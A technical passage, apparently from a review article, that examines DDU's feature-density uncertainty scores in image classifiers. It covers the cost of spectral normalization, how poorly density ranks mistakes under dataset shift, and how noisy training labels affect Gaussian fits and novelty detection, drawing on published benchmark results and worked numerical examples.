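Using a better network had a much larger effect. When Gillis and colleagues replaced the small network (82% accuracy) with a Wide-ResNet (93.5%), the certificates' AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.223 to 0.792. They conclude that the quality of the features matters more than their smoothness. This agrees with the comparison of VGG-16 and the Wide-ResNet above, where every score improved with the better network. In both comparisons, though, the new architecture changed several things at once.

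They also compared Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks that differed only in training. Three of them had adversarial training, which makes a network's outputs smoother by teaching it to give the same answer when an image is changed slightly to mislead it. The certificates' AUROC for house numbers was 0.839 with standard training but 0.509 to 0.622 with adversarial training, and the ensembles of output layers also got worse.

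A network that is insensitive to small changes satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition's limit on stretching distances, but it may violate the limit on shrinking them by discarding differences that reveal novelty. However, adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 95% to between 87% and 90%, so the poorer detection could come from poorer features in general. The result is a reason to be cautious about pursuing smoothness alone, but it isn't direct evidence against spectral normalization.

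### What normalization costs

Spectral normalization has little effect on classification. In the 25 runs by Mukhoti and colleagues, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.98% without it and 95.97% with it. Jimenez and Katzfuss found 96.00% in both cases over ten runs, with nearly identical calibration errors.

Spectral normalization might still make softmax entropy worse at detecting ambiguity. In Jimenez and Katzfuss's Dirty-MNIST test, entropy's AUROC for separating clear from ambiguous digits was 0.97 without normalization and 0.84 with it. But Steger and colleagues' normalized ResNet-18 reached 0.938 on the same kind of test, averaged over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.007. So normalization doesn't necessarily cause a drop to 0.84, and any typical loss is probably much smaller.

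The clearer drawback is longer training time. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Postels and colleagues measured 1.14 milliseconds per training image for an ordinary network and 2.26 for DDU. The reconstruction-based method, which also fits Gaussians to the features but has no spectral normalization, took 1.34, so normalization probably accounts for most of DDU's extra time.

Doubling the training time may be acceptable for a new network, since a five-network ensemble takes five times as long to train. The trade-off is worse for someone who already has a trained residual network, because they can fit Gaussians to its existing features in one pass over the training set, and retraining with spectral normalization improved the density's AUROC by less than 0.02 in every CIFAR-10 comparison above.

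## Does low density warn of mistakes on shifted data?

Images taken in fog still show cars and pedestrians, but they no longer look like the training set. Under this kind of dataset shift, a low density could mean that the image has changed or that the classifier is likely to be wrong about it. A score can detect the change perfectly without helping to predict mistakes.

Suppose a novelty score gives these values to four digits, two of which someone has brightened:

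| Digit | Novelty score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | right |
| Ordinary | 2 | wrong |
| Brightened | 3 | wrong |
| Brightened | 4 | right |

Both brightened digits score higher than both ordinary ones, so the AUROC for detecting the change is 1. The AUROC for detecting mistakes compares each wrong prediction with each right one. Both wrong predictions score above the first digit and below the last, so the wrong prediction scores higher in two of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

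Postels and colleagues point out that detecting a change in the data doesn't require knowing anything about the classifier. A detector of brightened images works equally well for two classifiers that make different mistakes on the same images, but no single ranking can put both sets of mistakes first. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU among the best methods for novelty detection and treat selective prediction, which depends on ranking mistakes first, as a separate task.

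A change detector does predict mistakes to some extent if the change makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose half the images are clean, with an error rate of 10%, and half are corrupted, with an error rate of 40%. Then 80% of the wrong predictions are on corrupted images, compared with 40% of the right ones. A score that separates the two halves perfectly, but orders the images within each half at random, has an AUROC for mistakes of

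$$0.5 + \frac{0.8 - 0.4}{2} = 0.70$$

If the error rate is the same in both halves, the AUROC falls to 0.5. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) notes that accuracy does not always fall steadily as images shift, so this can happen in practice.

### Detecting corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well several scores separate these copies from clean images, averaging over the types of corruption, for a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-110 and a DenseNet-121. With all four networks, density detected corruption better than softmax entropy or SNGP, and often about as well as a deep ensemble.

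The AUROCs in their plots range from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so mild corruption is hard to detect even with the best methods. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports similar results for scores based on class probabilities. The highest softmax probability of an ordinary network gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.564 at the lowest severity and 0.750 at the highest. Yoon and Kim's evidential network, which shrinks its logits when the density is low, reached 0.579 and 0.777. Including density therefore helped a little, and slightly more at high severity.

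Density is not always the best detector of corruption, since it came last on mildly corrupted ImageNet images in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark.

### Ranking right and wrong predictions

Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores predict mistakes on shifted data. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then applied 15 corruptions at five severities to the test images. For each corruption, they pooled the clean images with all five severities and measured how well each score ranked wrong predictions above right ones. They averaged the results over the corruptions and five training runs.

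They also tested segmentation, treating each pixel as a separate prediction. Cityscapes-C applies the same corruptions to street photographs. For CARLA-C, the team trained networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then gradually lowered the sun below the horizon and added increasing amounts of rain.

| AUROC, wrong vs right predictions | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
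|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU's density does worse than softmax entropy on all four datasets, and on CARLA-C it is slightly worse than guessing. SNGP is the only single-network method that roughly matches or beats softmax entropy on all four.

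Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but it depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether a confidence of 90% means 90% accuracy. They also report rAULC, which measures how much more accurate the most certain predictions are than predictions on average, as a fraction of what a perfect ordering would achieve. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. DDU scored 0.441 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.038 on CARLA-C, while softmax entropy scored 0.708 and 0.818.

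Even DDU's AUROC of 0.673 on CIFAR-10-C may reflect little ability to tell which individual images are misclassified. Suppose accuracy falls from 88% on clean images to 84%, 80%, 74%, 66% and 54% at the five severities. A score that ordered these six sets perfectly, but couldn't tell right from wrong predictions within any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.67.

### A weak version of DDU

The comparison has a serious flaw because Postels and colleagues wrote their own version of DDU, which was also poor at detecting novelty. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, its density detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.663, compared with 0.948 for the original ResNet-50. Their network was also less accurate (88.4% versus about 95%). The low scores for ranking mistakes could therefore come from poor features or a poor fit rather than a general weakness of density.

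The same study includes two other methods that fit Gaussians to features but train the network differently. One, called MIR, trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features. The other, DCU, starts with contrastive pretraining, in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same image. Their densities detected house numbers much better:

| AUROC | House numbers (trained on CIFAR-10) | Mistakes, CIFAR-10-C | Mistakes, CIFAR-100-C |
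|---|---|---|---|
| DDU density | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| MIR density | 0.916 | 0.790 | 0.726 |
| DCU density | 0.992 | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| Softmax entropy | – | 0.782 | 0.762 |

DCU's density detects house numbers almost perfectly and ranks mistakes much better than this version of DDU did, but it only matches the entropy of an ordinary network at ranking mistakes. The comparison is not exact, because DCU's network is more accurate than the others (94.5%) and makes different mistakes. The original DDU would probably have scored well above 0.673, but these results give little reason to expect it to beat softmax entropy.

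### Why density misses mistakes

Postels and colleagues suggest that an input's place in feature space depends on many things that have nothing to do with whether the prediction is right. The earlier example with two features, where the classifier uses $z_1$ and ignores $z_2$, shows how this can happen. Suppose a change in lighting moves a typical 4 from (0, 0) to one of two other places:

| Features of a 4 | Log-density | Probability of class 4 | Prediction |
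|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), before the change | −2.5 | 0.9997 | right |
| (0, 4) | −10.5 | 0.9997 | right |
| (4, 0) | −2.5 | 0.0003 | wrong |

At (0, 4), the density falls far below the cutoff of −7, but the classifier is as accurate as before because it doesn't use $z_2$. At (4, 0), the image has the features of a typical 9. The prediction is wrong, but the density is high and the entropy is low, so neither of DDU's scores warns of the mistake.

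If both kinds of movement are common, a density score can do worse than chance. This may have happened on CARLA-C. In one example with the sun below the horizon, the networks labelled almost the whole sky as "building", and the ordinary softmax network did so with high confidence. If a dark sky has features like those of a building, DDU would give high density to a large area of mislabelled pixels. Postels and colleagues don't show DDU's output for that scene, so this is a guess.

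Their second explanation is that a density describes the inputs as represented by one network and leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. That can't explain why density does worse than softmax entropy, which also comes from one network with fixed weights, but it might help explain why dropout and ensembles do better than both on most of the datasets.

Another reason may be that Postels and colleagues scored dropout and ensembles by mutual information. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, mutual information and expected entropy, the ambiguity score, ranked CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order for most methods. This overlap makes it harder to separate ambiguity from novelty, but it should help predict mistakes, because networks make mistakes on both ambiguous and novel images.

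### Ultrasound from other hospitals

Medical images show the same difference between detecting change and predicting mistakes. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied fetal ultrasound. The main task was to identify whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained networks on the same images for other tasks, such as identifying which of three scanner models took the image. For every task, they trained networks with eight uncertainty methods, including DDU, and five random seeds.

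The shifted images came from another site with similar scanners and from African clinics with less advanced ones. Accuracy on the main task fell on the other site's images and further on the African images.

With almost every method, uncertainty from the scanner networks detected these shifts best. This makes sense, because a network that recognizes scanners has to encode texture and noise. But when the team used the same scores to decide which of the main classifier's predictions to discard, the remaining predictions were generally more accurate with uncertainty from networks trained on the main task.

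The study shows that features can become more sensitive to a shift while becoming less informative about mistakes. A change in training that improves DDU's novelty detection may therefore not improve its ranking of mistakes. The study compares what the networks learned to recognize, so it doesn't show whether density or entropy is better.

### The opposite result on Pascal VOC

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether density predicts mistakes in segmentation, using photographs from Pascal VOC. They found that DDU's density did so better than softmax entropy, MC dropout or an ensemble. At each of a series of thresholds, they labelled each pixel certain or uncertain and computed three proportions.

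Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 pixels correctly. A method calls 75 pixels certain, of which 70 are right, and 25 uncertain, of which 15 are wrong:

| Proportion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certain pixels that are right | 70 / 75 | 0.93 |
| Wrong pixels that are uncertain | 15 / 20 | 0.75 |
| Pixels that are right and certain, or wrong and uncertain | (70 + 15) / 100 | 0.85 |

DDU was better than the other methods on all three proportions, but these results probably all reflect the same fact, that pixels with low density were wrong more often than the pixels the other methods called uncertain. If every method calls the same share of pixels uncertain and the networks are about equally accurate, catching one more wrong pixel raises all three proportions at once. Both conditions seem to hold, since the plots mark the thresholds as percentiles and the networks' segmentation scores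 were almost identical, between 78.5 and 78.6.

In one photograph, the density was low across the whole of a large patch that the network had mislabelled. The entropy was high only along the edges of objects, so entropy alone would have missed most of the mistake.

The most obvious difference from Postels and colleagues' experiments is that the Pascal VOC photographs were not shifted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that low density can indicate a rare kind of input even when the distribution has not changed. A network has trained on few examples of rare kinds of pixels, so it should make more mistakes on them, and low density then predicts mistakes. This relationship weakens if rain or poor light lowers the density of nearly every pixel, including those the network still gets right.

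Other uncertainty scores also get worse under shift. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images and measured how well an uncertainty score ranked wrong pixels above right ones:

| Shift | Dice score of the segmentation | AUROC of the uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 |

The uncertainty's AUROC lost about 44% of its advantage over chance (0.5) under mild shift and about 42% under strong shift. The paper describes the uncertainty as more robust than the segmentation because its AUROC fell by only 14% under strong shift, but that percentage is measured from 0 rather than from chance. The loss is similar in size to the gap between DDU and softmax entropy on Cityscapes-C, so shift could plausibly account for much of the conflict with Pascal VOC. It can't explain all of it, because softmax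 entropy beat density on the same shifted images.

The Gaussians may also have differed. Mukhoti and colleagues ignored pixel position when fitting theirs, because they had compared two distant positions and found that the features of a class were similar in both. Postels and colleagues describe fitting a separate mixture of 20 Gaussians, one for each class, at every position. If they did so, each mixture was fitted to far fewer examples and would have described a class poorly in parts of the image where that class rarely appears.

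Their account is unclear, however, because they also state that the distribution is the same at every position, and for MIR the supplement describes a single mixture shared by all positions. Either way, how they handle positions can't explain the results on CIFAR, where each image has one feature vector and one label.

No experiment here changes only the shift or only the Gaussians. Running the Pascal VOC network on corrupted Pascal VOC photographs, with its Gaussians unchanged, would show how much of the difference comes from shift alone.

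### Using both scores

In DDU's defense, it uses entropy, not density, to rank mistakes among familiar inputs. A test of density alone therefore leaves out the score that should catch most ordinary mistakes. Postels and colleagues did not test the two scores together.

Whether the combination helps depends on how harmful the shift is. Suppose again that half the images are clean and half corrupted, and that density separates the halves perfectly but is uninformative within them. Entropy ranks wrong predictions above right ones in 80% of pairs, whichever half the images come from. In the table, a harmless shift leaves the error rate at 10%, while a harmful one raises it to 40%:

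| AUROC for mistakes | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Entropy alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DDU's rule | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Density first, then entropy within each half | 0.65 | 0.83 |

DDU's rule ranks every corrupted image above every clean one and ignores the entropy of the corrupted images, which are half the set. As a result, it does worse than entropy alone in both columns, though better than density alone. Ranking by entropy within each half closes the gap with entropy alone when the shift is harmful, but not when it is harmless.

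The example assumes that entropy works as well on corrupted images as on clean ones, which favours entropy. If corruption makes the network confidently wrong, entropy would do worse and density would be more useful.

Heidrich and colleagues tested another combination in their driving system. Instead of rejecting scenes with low density, they used the density to set the softmax temperature, so that less familiar scenes got less confident predictions. Their formula is

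$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{train}} \times \lambda\,(\bar u_{\text{scene}} - \bar u_{\text{train}})$$

where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty and $\lambda$ a constant chosen on clean data. Taken literally, this gives a scene of average uncertainty a temperature of zero, so the printed formula must leave something out.

Adjusting a single network's temperature by feature density halved the calibration error on corrupted scenes, from 3.52 percentage points with a fixed temperature to 1.71. On clean scenes, the error fell from 2.84 to 1.99. An ensemble of five networks with the same kind of adjustment did about as well on corrupted scenes, with an error of 1.73 points. Setting the temperature by an ordinary network's softmax uncertainty barely reduced the error, from 3.50 to 3.43 points. Density therefore carried information about a scene's average error rate that the softmax lacked.

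This doesn't show that the combination ranks mistakes better. The temperature depends on a scene's average uncertainty, so it is the same for every cube in the scene and hardly changes which cubes seem most doubtful. The average negative log-probability of the correct class, which also depends on how well right and wrong predictions are told apart within a scene, improved only from 0.288 to 0.282. The ensemble's was 0.246, partly because its predictions were more accurate.

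*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) learns from data how much a large distance should reduce trust in a prediction. It blends the model's prediction with a fallback, much like the blend Liu and colleagues derived for SNGP. For classification, it blends the logits instead of the probabilities. The model's weight lies between 0 and 1 and never increases as the Mahalanobis distance from the training data grows. A small network learns this weight from held-out examples by maximizing the probability of the correct labels. If distance is a poor predictor of mistakes on those examples, the weight can stay nearly constant over the distances they cover.

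Ziomek and colleagues report better calibration under shift on image classification, and they found that predictions got worse on average as the distance grew. This supports using distance as a warning, although distance can still rank individual images poorly when the average trend holds. They acknowledge that the method works only if the distance is informative about failure. The held-out examples all come from the familiar distribution, so the method assumes that distance predicts mistakes on shifted images in the same way as on familiar ones. That assumption fails for a change like the move to (0, 4) above, where the distance grows and the prediction stays right.

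## What happens when the training labels are wrong?

A clearly written 4 fits only one label, so labeling it 9 is a mistake, however often people do it. The scrawl fits both labels, so the sampled labels in Ambiguous-MNIST are not mistakes. A classifier can't easily tell the two cases apart, since both pair a 4-like shape with the label 9. Researchers often treat them alike too. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, count wrong labels as the usual source of data uncertainty in classification, and de Jong and colleagues shuffled labels to produce aleatoric uncertainty.

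Label noise comes in three kinds, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, explain:

- With uniform noise, every image has the same chance of a wrong label, as if the labeller sometimes pressed a random key.
- With class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class. For example, 4s may become 9s more often than 0s become anything else.
- With image-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the image, so an untidy 4 is at more risk than a neat one.

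Human labeling mistakes mostly depend on the image. They are more common on images that are hard to read, so wrong labels and ambiguity tend to occur together.

DDU uses the labels twice, once to train the network and once to fit the Gaussians. Wrong labels can therefore distort either the features or the density fitted to them.

### Gaussians fitted to the wrong images

Suppose first that the features stay where they would be with correct labels, so that only the fit suffers. A fraction $e$ of the images labelled as one class are intruders from another. The genuine members have mean $\mu$, the intruders have mean $\mu'$, and both have covariance $\Sigma$. The fitted Gaussian then has

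$$\hat\mu = \mu + e(\mu'-\mu), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \Sigma + e(1-e)(\mu'-\mu)(\mu'-\mu)^\top$$

The extra variance arises because neither group is centred on the fitted mean. If the true means are a distance $g$ apart, the mean of the correctly labelled examples is $eg$ from the fitted mean, and the mean of the mislabelled examples is $(1-e)g$ from it. The average squared distance, weighted by group size, is $(1-e)(eg)^2 + e\big((1-e)g\big)^2 = e(1-e)g^2$.

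Suppose two classes have one-dimensional features with true means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 in each class. If 20% of the images labelled as the first class belong to the second, the first class's fitted mean is 0.8 and its variance is $1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 16 = 3.56$. With correct labels, the log-density of the first class's Gaussian is 12.5 nats lower at −5, an outlier, than at 0, a typical point. With the mislabelled images, it is only 4.6 nats lower. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which outlying training features stretch the covariance towards novel inputs and reduce the Mahalanobis distance of those inputs.

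The outlier still has a lower density than almost any familiar point, so the ranking barely changes in one dimension. The loss matters more with hundreds of features. In the earlier example with 640 features, a displacement of 10 standard deviations gave an AUROC of 0.97, but the same 20% share of mislabeled points lowers it to 0.74 if the displacement points directly away from the other class.

Wrong labels widen the Gaussians, which raises the density between the classes, as ambiguous training examples do. If 20% of the examples given each label belong to the other class, the total log-density rises from −2.9 to −1.8 at the midpoint (2) and falls from −1.6 to −2.1 at the centre of the first class. The midpoint therefore now looks more familiar than a typical image.

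The damage is limited because mislabeled examples add variance only along the lines that connect class means. With ten classes, those lines span at most nine directions. An input that is unusual in any of the other 503 directions of a 512-dimensional feature space is as far from the Gaussians as before. But those nine directions best separate the classes, and an image that only weakly resembles several classes may well fall between their means.

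With a separate covariance for each class, mislabelled examples inflate the variance of only the classes they are added to. If only one class in ten had the extra variance of 2.56, a shared covariance would add 0.256 to every class. DDU, which uses separate covariances, would then be worse than the Mahalanobis score near that class and better elsewhere.

Wrong labels raise the entropy score because the softmax learns how often they occur. With ten classes and 20% uniform noise, the best prediction for a clear digit is 0.8 for its true class and 0.022 for each of the others. Its entropy is 0.94, higher than the 0.69 of a scrawl split evenly between two digits on clean data. The noise also raises the scrawl's entropy, to 1.41, so it still scores higher than the clear digit, but a threshold chosen on clean data would classify every digit as ambiguous. Class-dependent noise raises the entropy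 of clear images only in the affected classes, so they can score higher than ambiguous images from other classes.

### When the network memorizes wrong labels

A large network can also learn the wrong labels one by one. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true classes, even for many of the wrongly labelled images, but later it memorized the wrong labels. They proved that a linear classifier does the same if it has almost as many features as training examples.

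The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Early in training, this difference is similar for all examples, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns. Once the network gives a typical 4 a probability of 0.99, the difference is only 0.01 for a correctly labelled 4 but 0.99 for a 4 labelled as a 9. The wrong labels then dominate the gradient, even if they are a minority.

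To fit wrong labels, the network has to move the features of the mislabelled images. The final layer can only draw flat boundaries, so the features of a 4 labelled as a 9 must end up on the 9s' side. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects new images. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. They measured memorization by how far the features of relabelled training images lay from those of test images in their true class.

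The more the networks memorized, the more the features of *test* images spread out within each class. Separating near-identical training images makes a network less consistent on new images. Label smoothing, which replaces a label of (1, 0) with something like (0.95, 0.05), reduced memorization at a given noise level but didn't change how much the features spread at a given level of memorization.

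For a density score, this error is the opposite of the first. If the network memorized the wrong labels completely, mislabeled training images would have the features of their assigned class, and the fitted Gaussians would be narrow. Test features would spread beyond them, so familiar images would look novel. In one dimension, if training features have a standard deviation of 1 and test features have a standard deviation of 2, a cutoff that flags 1% of training images as novel flags 20% of test images.

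Real networks probably fall between the two regimes. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2019) plotted the training features of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% uniform label noise. The wrongly labelled images were scattered around the clusters like outliers.

Memorization also lowers the entropy of training images towards zero, including those with wrong labels. In an experiment from *Distributional Generalization* (2020), a network learned to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects from training data in which 30% of the cats were labelled "object". It fitted its training labels exactly and classified roughly 30% of the *test* cats as objects, with little effect on other animals. A network that treated the noise as ambiguity would instead give every cat probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.61. If the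 trained network is as confident about test cats as about training cats, the entropy can't be used to detect these mistakes. If the misclassified cats' features also lie among those of the objects, the density can't be used either.

Spectral normalization might reduce memorization, because it limits how far a network can push similar images apart. DDU's limit of 3 per layer is too loose to guarantee this. There is limited evidence from SNGP, which Fortuin and colleagues tested on a toy dataset of concentric circles with noisy labels. It predicted the labels more accurately than an ordinary network (84.1% against 80.4%) but still followed the shape of the noise. Their own version of SNGP, which adds a learned noise term to the logits, reached 86.6%.

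### Human labelling mistakes

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the largest study of label noise and novelty detection. They trained three architectures, including a ResNet-18, on 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with human mistakes and twelve with synthetic noise at matching rates. They used three random seeds and kept two checkpoints (saved versions) of each network, which gave 396 classifiers. They applied 20 detectors to every classifier and took the median AUROC over seven collections of novel images.

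The human labels for CIFAR-10 came from a project in which three people labelled each training image. The error rate is 9% with the majority label, 17% with a random one of the three, and 40% with the worst of the three. Even at 9%, the median AUROC over all detectors and networks fell by more than 5 percentage points.

The table gives each detector's best result among the 18 classifiers trained on each set of labels. The "Gram matrices" method compares correlations between features, at several depths of the network, with their range in training.

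| Best AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis score | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Gram matrices | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.886 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Energy score | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |

The Mahalanobis score drops by 0.08 with only 9% of labels wrong, but it stays ahead of the largest softmax probability at every noise rate. It also does better with 17% of labels wrong than with 9%, which is hard to explain by the noise. Each entry is the best of 18 classifiers, so a single network that does well by chance can raise it, and differences of a few hundredths mean little.

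Results on other datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-100, the best Mahalanobis result fell from 0.801 to 0.750 with 40% of the labels wrong. On Clothing1M, a set of photographs from shopping websites, it rose from 0.871 to 0.910 with 38% of the labels wrong.

The detectors most robust to wrong labels mostly measure distance in feature space and don't rely on the predicted class. Those based on Gram matrices and on Mahalanobis distances at several depths lost the least AUROC for a given loss of accuracy. Both worked well with the ResNet-18 but were sometimes worse than chance with the other two architectures.

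Most detectors performed better with human mistakes than with synthetic noise at the same rate, and uniform noise was the hardest. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that a classifier can stay confident about some images when mistakes are concentrated on others, whereas uniform noise lowers its confidence on all images. The Mahalanobis score is an exception on CIFAR-10. Its best results with uniform noise were 0.930, 0.875 and 0.892 at the three rates, higher than with human mistakes at two of them.

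The team also compared the last checkpoint with an earlier one that had the best validation accuracy. Almost all detectors were better at detecting novelty with the earlier checkpoint, as one would expect if memorization late in training damages the features. But the team chose that checkpoint using clean validation labels, which someone with only noisy labels wouldn't have.

The Mahalanobis score did better when the team computed its Gaussian means and covariance from the noisy training set than from the much smaller clean validation set, which for CIFAR-10 has 1,000 images, or about 100 per class. DDU would depend even more on the larger set because it fits a separate covariance for each class, and 100 images are far too few to estimate a covariance of 512 features.

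None of this tests DDU directly. The Mahalanobis score is closely related, but it uses one covariance for all classes, and these networks had no spectral normalization. The only published test of DDU with deliberately wrong labels seems to be a toy example in the paper by Mukhoti and colleagues, with three clusters and 4% label noise.

### Misclassified images that look novel

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also split the familiar test images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. A detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its AUROCs for the two groups. With accuracy $a$,

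$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{right vs novel}} + (1-a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong vs novel}}$$

Suppose a detector separates correctly classified images from novel ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but separates misclassified images from novel ones no better than chance (0.5). If the classifier is 95% accurate, the detector's overall AUROC is 0.93. If noisy labels reduce the classifier's accuracy to 70%, the overall AUROC falls to 0.82, even though the detector separates each group from novel images as well as before.

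The largest softmax probability separated misclassified from novel images with a median AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. The Mahalanobis score was one of only four methods with a median of at least 0.6, and none of the others exceeded 0.55. The AUROC for separating these two groups had little or no correlation with classifier accuracy. More accurate classifiers scored higher overall largely because they misclassified fewer images.

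Confusing a misclassified input with a novel one may do no harm if the system rejects both. It matters more when people use DDU to decide what to fix. If familiar but misclassified images have low density, someone may collect examples of a new class instead of correcting the existing labels.

Training methods designed for noisy labels don't necessarily help. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested seven of them with the energy score. These are four of their results for CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, using novel images that look very different from the training images:

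| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC of energy score |
|---|---|---|
| PSSCL | 95.6% | 0.923 |
| DivideMix | 94.6% | 0.772 |
| RRL | 93.9% | 0.511 |
| UNICON | 93.7% | 0.929 |

The accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, but novelty detection ranges from chance level to good. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the exact order is uncertain. However, a gap of 0.4 is unlikely to be due to random variation between runs.

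Novel images overlapped mainly with misclassified images on which the classifier was uncertain. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for distinguishing misclassified images from novel ones was about 0.9 when the classifier was confident and 0.5 when it was uncertain. For DivideMix, switching from clean to noisy labels lowered the AUROC for all misclassified images from about 0.71 to 0.50 even though the number of mistakes fell, so image difficulty alone doesn't explain the overlap.

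Mao and colleagues report that in a few checks, other detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, did no better than the energy score. This conflicts with Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' finding that distance-based scores have an advantage. However, the networks in the two studies were trained very differently, and neither study shows how DDU's density would behave after training on noisy labels.

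### Repairing the labels or the fit

One remedy is to find the wrong labels and remove them. DDU's two scores can't do this alone, because they depend only on the input. A clear 4 labelled as a 9 has low entropy and high density, just like any other clear 4. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) points out that methods for finding labelling mistakes often look for a mismatch between the prediction and the given label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use predicted probabilities to estimate how often each true class receives each label, then remove the likely mistakes. They found several in MNIST, which people had presumed to be error-free. The predictions should come from a network that didn't train on the images being checked, since one that has memorized a wrong label will predict that label.

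Another approach is to build the noise into the Gaussian model, as *GMM Discriminant Analysis with Noisy Label for Each Class* (2022) does. The one-dimensional example shows why this can work. If 20% of the examples labeled as each class belong to the other, the fitted means are 0.8 and 3.2, a distance of 2.4. The mislabeling shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so the true distance is $2.4 / 0.6 = 4$. It also adds $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 4^2 = 2.56$ to the variance of each class, and subtracting this from the fitted variance of 3.56 gives the true variance of 1. The correction needs a good estimate of the noise rate, and it assumes that memorization hasn't moved the features.

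A robust fit doesn't need the noise rate. Lee, Yun and colleagues use the minimum covariance determinant, which looks for the subset of a class's images with the most compact covariance. Their algorithm starts with a random subset of slightly more than half the images and fits a Gaussian to it. It then keeps the images closest to that Gaussian and fits again. Intruders far from the main cluster drop out. The team used the resulting Gaussians, with one pooled covariance, to classify images with a DenseNet trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels:

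| Uniform noise | Softmax accuracy | Gaussians, ordinary fit | Gaussians, robust fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 67.7% |

Even the ordinary Gaussian fit is more accurate than the softmax when the training labels are noisy, so the features retain information about the true classes that the softmax layer doesn't use. The experiment didn't measure novelty detection, but a fit with fewer mislabeled examples should also give a better density.

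DDU could use the same estimator without retraining the network, provided that each class has enough images. The standard subset size is half of $N_c + D + 1$, where $N_c$ is the number of images in the class and $D$ is the number of features. With 512 features, that is 2,756 of the 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class. For CIFAR-100, it is 506 images, but each class has only 500.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, describe a method closer to what DDU needs. They compress the features with a random projection, then jointly fit robust means and covariances for several classes, with a separate covariance for each class. One version removes whole examples, and another removes only suspicious entries of a feature vector. They apply the method to tasks such as detecting machine-written text and adversarial images, but not to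 wrong labels.

Memorization of wrong labels has to be prevented during training, because a better fit of the Gaussian density can't undo it. The simplest way is to stop training early. The regularization by Liu, Razavian and colleagues instead keeps pulling the network towards the predictions it made before it began to memorize. Mao and colleagues found that an extended version of this method reached 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, compared with 79.4% for ordinary training, but they report no novelty results for it.

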